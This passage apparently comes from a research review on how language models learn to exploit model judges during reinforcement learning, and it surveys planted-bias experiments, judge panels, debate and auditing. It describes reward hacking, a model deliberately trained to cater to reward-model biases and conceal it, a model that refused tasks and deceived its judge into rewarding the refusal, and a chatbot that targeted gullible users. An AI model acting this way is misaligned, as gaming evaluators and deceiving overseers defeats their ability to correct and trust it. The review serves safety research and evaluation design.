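OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of empty answers on average and Claude 4 accepted 12.4%, with worst cases of 37.3% and 57.7%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary answers, but it accepted more than four times as many empty ones. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily training could exploit a judge.

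Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs had become the same empty phrase, which the judge kept rewarding.

Testing on known cases can miss such a weakness. Suppose a judge adds 2 points for a feature that appears in one answer in 1,000, and all answers are otherwise equally good. A test on 200 ordinary answers has an 82% chance of including no answer with the feature. Under the usual formula, training at an optimization strength of 5 would raise the feature's share from 0.1% to about 96%.

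The judge's consistency makes this worse, because a trick that works on it once keeps working. With several human raters, the same trick may fail on some of them, which lowers its average reward.

These studies show that a model judge can fail where a person almost certainly wouldn't. But people also accepted many wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study, and none of the studies gave people and model judges the same persuasive answers, so we can't tell from them which is harder to sway in general.

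### How soon training finds a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a test environment with a known bias that they added themselves. An ordinary judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds one chosen feature. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the trained model was Qwen3-4B.

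The researchers planted four biases, one per training run, for specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular structure. They tested each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on the medical questions of HealthBench. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the favored feature had also become common among high-scoring answers. Because this date depends on the thresholds used, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

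| Task and planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
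| VerInstruct, blessing phrases | never | – | – |
| HealthBench, structure | never | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. Within each task, exploitation started later in runs with a lower ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes a feature more common if it tends to appear in good answers, which gives the model more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in worse answers, so the model took longer to learn that it earned the bonus. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the model to learn this in the time available.

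Once discovered, a trick spread more slowly if it was harder to produce. When simply asked, the model produced self-praise in 95% of attempts but the required structure in only 66%, and the structure spread much more slowly than the other features.

Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On a test of instruction-following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a different model judge, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-praise also inflated that judge's scores.

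They then tested whether an auditing agent could detect the exploitation from training logs. The agent was a language model with tools for reading and analysing the logs. It was given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the planted bias. It flagged all six exploited runs. Its estimate of when the exploitation began was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the gradual structure run. An audit cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which examined 16 fixed points in training one at a time, missed three of the six runs.

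The agent was better at identifying when the problem began than what the problem was. In one case the problem was favoured words, but the agent attributed it to longer answers, even though its evidence included the favoured phrase. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without any.

### A model trained to please its evaluator

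In CHERRL, the model did not need to know anything about the judge, because the bonus was enough to reinforce the feature. A model that does know about the judge could go further. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents reporting that reward models make 52 specific mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and giving lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. After they trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes, it also exploited the other five more often.

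When a news article in the prompt reported another reward-model bias, the model also sometimes catered to that bias while answering a question about a different article. It catered less to biases that the article attributed to others, such as mathematicians. Models not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.

Marks and colleagues built this behaviour into the model and trained the model to hide it, so the experiment can't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. It does establish that a model can direct influence at a model judge instead of at people. The model added chocolate to recipes where few users would want it, because of what it had learned about reward models. The result also suggests a possible drawback of publishing judges' errors, because later models may train on the reports.

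Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the cause, one after 90 minutes. The fourth could only prompt the model and didn't find the cause. The data included documents that spelled out the supposed biases, so a habit with less obvious origins would probably be harder to trace.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. As before, the behaviour was deliberate and extended to biases left out of the training. After further training to conceal the behaviour, the model almost never admitted it, even when an automated questioner already knew about it.

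### Stronger judges and judges that reason

Using a more accurate judge can help. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with at most 81% accuracy left a trained model worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But a larger judge isn't always safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted five times as many empty responses as the 7-billion-parameter version. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that even an accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that omits what matters.

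Fixing a judge's known weakness works better than using a larger one. Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 20,000 extra examples of answers cut off after their first sentence, all labelled wrong. It then accepted 0.1% of empty responses, and its agreement with people was still 0.90. They didn't use the retrained judge to train another model. In a separate experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a similar repair cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found responses that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

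Restricting what the judge sees can also help. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, without the question, its acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. On that set, a judge also often needs the question to understand the answer.

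Asking the judge to reason before it decides has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues combined reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To test reasoning judges in training, Liu and colleagues treated the scores of a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference for quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then used these judges to train three other models. On ordinary answers, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned and a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't agreed with the reference about equally well, at 0.89 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

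Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it, whatever the judge's size. The judge's scores kept rising while the reference judge's scores fell. With reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, which looked like real improvement.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained this way and found that it consistently refused to do the task and deceived the judge into rewarding the refusal. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's outputs to a standard competitor's 89.6% of the time, which put the model above Gemini 2.5. Several attempts to warn the reference judge about the trick failed.

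The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so a trick that fooled them would probably fool the reference judge too. Reasoning judges trained without that access were exploited in the ordinary way. The two other trained models also scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the most alarming result comes from only one starting model.

### Panels from different developers

A trick that fools one judge might not fool others, so a developer could let several judges vote. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose two judges each err on 10% of answers. Both err on the same answer 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.6% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

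Real judges' errors do overlap about this much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would never exceed about 2.6.

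The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The result was similar on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The panel had 1.99 effective votes there and was right on 92.7% of items, while its best member was right on 95.5%.

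Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. With one judge per developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Asking the judges to reason first also lowered the effective number, to 1.94. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide four to six effective votes on the same kinds of items. That estimate uses human answers drawn at random from a pool, so it can't capture habits that particular people share. The same pool also defines the right answer.

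Better ways of combining votes have helped little so far. In Kohli's tests, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. *CARE* proposes estimating the judges' shared preferences, such as a preference for long answers, and separating them from quality. Gupta and Joshi report that this method beat majority voting on most tests, but nobody has tried it in training.

For influence, the number of effective votes isn't the whole problem, because a panel removes only the biases that its members don't share.

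A judge from another developer is more useful as a check on training than as an extra vote. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge understated the damage from training. Before training, it passed answers that a judge from another developer failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues add that a fixed bias in either judge can't by itself make their scores drift apart during training, so a growing gap is a real warning. The absence of a gap is less informative, since Liu and colleagues' reference judge also approved the outputs that had fooled the training judge.

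### Human audits of a sample

People can still check a sample of what the judge rewarded. In a blinded audit for CHERRL, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers according to whether a planted feature was absent, weak or dominant. All five gave the same label to 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. But they knew which feature to look for, unlike a developer auditing an ordinary run.

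If 5% of answers contain a trick, a random sample of 120 will almost certainly include one of them. If 1% do, the chance is about 70%. The auditor still has to recognize the trick. Sampling from the highest-scoring answers improves the odds, because the tricks raise scores.

Better judges also can't shrink an audit indefinitely. Kohli cites a proof that, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the correctly labelled data needed by more than half. In that case, a reliable estimate of quality that would take 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge adds.

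A model can persuade auditors just as it can persuade any other rater. Their one advantage is that the model hasn't trained on their verdicts, and they lose part of that advantage each time the developer changes the reward to match those verdicts.

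## What is lost when influence is suppressed

Most of these remedies withhold information from the evaluator or stop her from acting on it. A user's opinion, a model's explanation or a rater's own impression may mislead her, but it may also contain information she needs. The NIH reviewers closest to a field were both more biased and better informed. French employers interviewed fewer minority candidates when résumés had no names, and judges who worked without a medical rubric preferred the model that had never been trained on it. An organization therefore has to consider how useful the information is before suppressing influence.

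### When ignoring a signal beats using it

Powell's model gives an exact answer for a single decision. As before, the product manager chooses a marketing campaign, and the input manager can slant the focus group she relies on. Suppose both managers have stakes a, their ideal campaigns are D apart, and the product manager puts weight w on the focus group's signal. Her prior precision q is 1 divided by the variance of consumers' preferences, so it is high when she can already guess them well.

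1. If she ignores the signal, her average squared error is 1/q.
2. If she uses the signal, the error falls by w/q.
3. Each manager loses a/2 for every unit of squared error, so together they gain a × w/q from the signal.
4. Using the signal also invites influence of a × D × w, which costs half its square.

She should therefore use the signal if

a × w/q > (a × D × w)²/2

Suppose the stakes are 2, the weight is 0.75 and the prior precision is 1. The better policy then depends on how much the managers disagree:

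| Disagreement | Gain from the signal | Cost of lobbying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | Use the signal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.53 | Ignore it |

A rule that shuts out the signal beats her judgment when disagreement exceeds about 1.15. The threshold for the harmonious and divided firms was higher, about 1.4, because the signal had a weight of only one half.

Powell's own result concerns one manager who controls two decisions. The manager's colleague then lobbies twice as hard, which quadruples the cost but only doubles the signal's value. With the same numbers, the firm should restrict access to the manager once disagreement reaches about 0.82. A firm that gives one person more decisions therefore has reason to restrict access to her at a lower level of disagreement.

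A more accurate signal can also make the firm worse off, because the gain from using the signal rises in proportion to its weight, but the loss rises with the square of the weight. When the disagreement is 1.5, the signal is worth using only if its weight is below about 0.44.

Powell also lets the managers add noise to the signal, so they can use it partly instead of fully or not at all. If noise cuts the signal's weight to 30%, the gain falls to 30% but the loss falls to 9%. At a disagreement of 1.5, the firm then gains 0.45 and loses 0.23, which is better than either ignoring the signal or using it fully. In this model, partly using the signal is always better than ignoring it, because a little information attracts very little lobbying.

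The threshold depends on two of Powell's simplifications, that lobbying adds no noise to the signal and requires no useful research. If lobbying did add noise, the rule would outperform judgment in more cases, and if it required useful research, in fewer. The exact numbers also depend on the assumption that the cost of lobbying rises with the square of the effort.

### What the terms become in training

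A developer can measure rough counterparts of most of these terms:

| Term in the model | Nearest counterpart in training | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Optimization strength | The drift penalty and length of training |
| Weight on the signal | How far the material changes scores | Score the same answers with and without it |
| Prior precision | The evaluator's accuracy without the material | Test her on answers of known quality |
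| Disagreement | None, since a model needs no preferred outcome | As a substitute, how often the most persuasive answer is not the best |
| Cost of lobbying | Lost answer quality | Compare models trained with and without the material |

A model has no working hours to lose to influence activity, so the harm must be defined differently. To measure the net effect of a model's explanations, a developer could train two copies, showing the evaluator the explanations in one run and hiding them in the other, and then compare the quality of the answers by an independent standard. To separate the benefit from the harm, the developer could measure how much the explanations improve the evaluator's accuracy, first on answers from before training and then on answers from after it. The drop between the two measurements is the benefit lost to influence.

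In the firm, the stakes determine both how much a good decision is worth to the managers and how hard one of them lobbies. In training these are separate, because the value of a correct answer to users doesn't depend on the optimization strength. The numerical threshold therefore doesn't apply to training, although the trade-off does.

Most experiments test only whether people or model judges become more accurate when they see more material, using answers from models not yet trained on those judges' feedback. The results probably overstate how useful the same material would remain during training.

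### What explanations add

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column matters most for training and shows agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones.

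| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The differences start out negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

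Whether an explanation makes a rater more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, explanations without sources raised raters' accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. They would help on average if the model were right more than about 30% of the time. A model that learned to explain its wrong answers more convincingly would raise that threshold.

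Explanations can also expose mistakes. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. Training could remove this benefit, since the model Wen and colleagues trained on feedback became more consistent when arguing for wrong answers.

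Newer experiments have mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations, 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on how much people relied on the system, whether it was right or wrong, although people rated them as helpful. A rater's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its value.

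*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested one-sided argument by having people judge claims about COVID-19, first alone and then after questioning a GPT-4o adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The share of people who held the adviser's position rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The adviser moved people about equally far in both cases, and their overall accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

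This is a harsh test because the adviser is assigned a position, whereas a model in ordinary use usually argues for an answer it has chosen itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they held. If so, a persuasive argument is some evidence of what the model believes, though this helps a rater only when that belief is correct.

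### Adding an opponent

A developer can keep the persuasive material and add someone who argues against it. When Rahman and colleagues had two advisers argue opposite sides, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The benefit was clearest among people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, who did worse after hearing one adviser but better after hearing two.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed at about 50%. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve.

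Model judges responded less predictably. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer can't assume that arguments that help people will also help the model judges that replace them.

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the model that wrote an answer defended it, and a separate critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. On 976 programming problems, one judge obtained these scores, where 1 means that it classified every answer correctly:

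| What the judge saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 |
| Answer and its author's defence | 0.692 |
| Answer and the critic's opening statement | 0.846 |
| Answer and a full debate | 0.833 |

The critic's opening statement improved the judge's score a great deal, while the defence added little. Part of the critic's gain arose because the original instructions made the judge too suspicious when it worked alone. With simpler instructions, the judge scored 0.746 when it saw only the answer, and the critic's contribution fell from 0.185 to 0.101. When a larger model judged under the original instructions, the contribution was 0.046. This fits Powell's model, in which a signal is worth less to someone who already knows more.

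Debate did not help in two of the five pairs of models. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge had verified the answer independently 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. Extra information can therefore reduce how much an evaluator checks for itself.

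Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, supply the test that the other experiments lack, because they trained a model against the judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems with known answers but kept those answers out of the reward:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues against the solution.
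3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable during training while the rewards kept rising. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy then held up with a critic and declined without one. This later difference matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

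The critic in the debate is also rewarded for persuading the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew very long and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit sometimes keeps a critic from making a useful point.

### What user context adds

There is less evidence on the value of facts about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) had a model judge rate the safety of chatbot answers with and without detailed information about the person asking. The ratings differed significantly, especially for highly vulnerable users, and the judge identified risks with the information that it missed without it. For example, a judge might rate advice to cut back sharply on food as safe if it has no information that the user is recovering from an eating disorder.

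This supports keeping facts about the user when a developer removes the user's opinions. It doesn't show that the better-informed judge was always right, because describing someone as vulnerable could also make a judge too cautious. It also doesn't show how training on such ratings would affect a model. The simulated therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used notes about its users to single out the gullible ones. The developer may therefore want to show such facts to the evaluator but not to the model, although the model then couldn't use them to adapt its advice to the user.

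### Letting through what the evaluator can check

The diamond company De Beers used a partial restriction in a sales system that Milgrom and Roberts describe in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle. The company assembled a box of rough stones for each buyer and set a price that the buyer couldn't negotiate. Buyers who refused a box lost their place on the list of customers. This removed the reason to spend days estimating the value of every stone for an argument over price. But a buyer could still claim that a stone was in the wrong category, which both sides could check, and the staff corrected the box if they agreed.

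In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar distinction on people who checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web for evidence and reached a verdict. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, it helped them where it was right without hurting them where it was wrong.

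*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a comparable result for claims about data. Citations that linked to the underlying analysis made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing people the code was less effective against incorrect claims, perhaps because the steps were harder to follow. Evidence is useful only if the evaluator can check it in the time she has.

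These results involve mostly honest evidence. Kim and colleagues used real and generally accurate sources, and Jain and colleagues' assistant had not learned to win the raters' approval. But a model in training could choose quotations that mislead out of context. A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate system collect the evidence, so that the model doesn't control what the rater sees.

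The best form of help also changed with experience. As the raters in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test from time to time.

### Scoring twice

A rater can also score an answer both before and after she sees the explanation. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recorded judgments in this order. The explanation can't affect the first score, and the difference between the two scores shows how much it changed her judgment.

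The size of that movement doesn't show whether it was an improvement. Rahman and colleagues found that people changed their answers in 35 to 38% of sessions with one adviser and in only 24 to 28% of debates, yet the debates made them more accurate. The developer needs some questions with known answers to find out which kinds of material move raters towards the truth.

The two scores can then be combined much as Powell's partly open door would suggest:

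final score = first score + k × (second score − first score)

Here k, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of an explanation's effect that counts toward the score. Suppose a rater puts the correct answer 1 point ahead, but a persuasive explanation adds 2 points to the wrong one. With k at 1, the wrong answer leads by 1 point, and with k at 0.3, the correct answer still leads by 0.4. The same setting would discard 70% of what an honest explanation adds. A developer could use a high k for test results and a low one for unsupported argument. None of these studies trained a model on scores combined in this way, so the benefit is still hypothetical.

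### Rules for some cases and judgment for others

Jain and colleagues show that dividing cases between evaluators can work better than using one evaluator for everything. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. People decided the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences, on which they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, and giving the people evidence raised it to 91.3%.

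Human confidence can also help sort cases. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. But only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold, so the developer would need another way to score the rest.

Powell's threshold suggests sorting cases instead by how far persuasion and quality diverge, and using rules where they diverge most. Developers could estimate this divergence by topic, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did when they found that Chatbot Arena's raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A factual question from a user who is attached to the wrong answer is a good case for a rule such as blinding.

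Personal advice is a harder case. Users often want agreement, which favours a rule, but their own accounts are more valuable because the rater knows little about their lives. In the worked example, cutting the prior precision from 1 to 0.25 raises the threshold for disagreement from about 1.15 to 2.3. A large disagreement alone therefore does not justify ignoring the user's account, and a developer might do better to keep it and add a critic.

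Whatever criterion the developer uses to sort cases, they should apply it to the prompt, before the model answers. If the answer could affect the choice of evaluator, training would reward the model for writing answers that get sent to the evaluator it can most easily sway.
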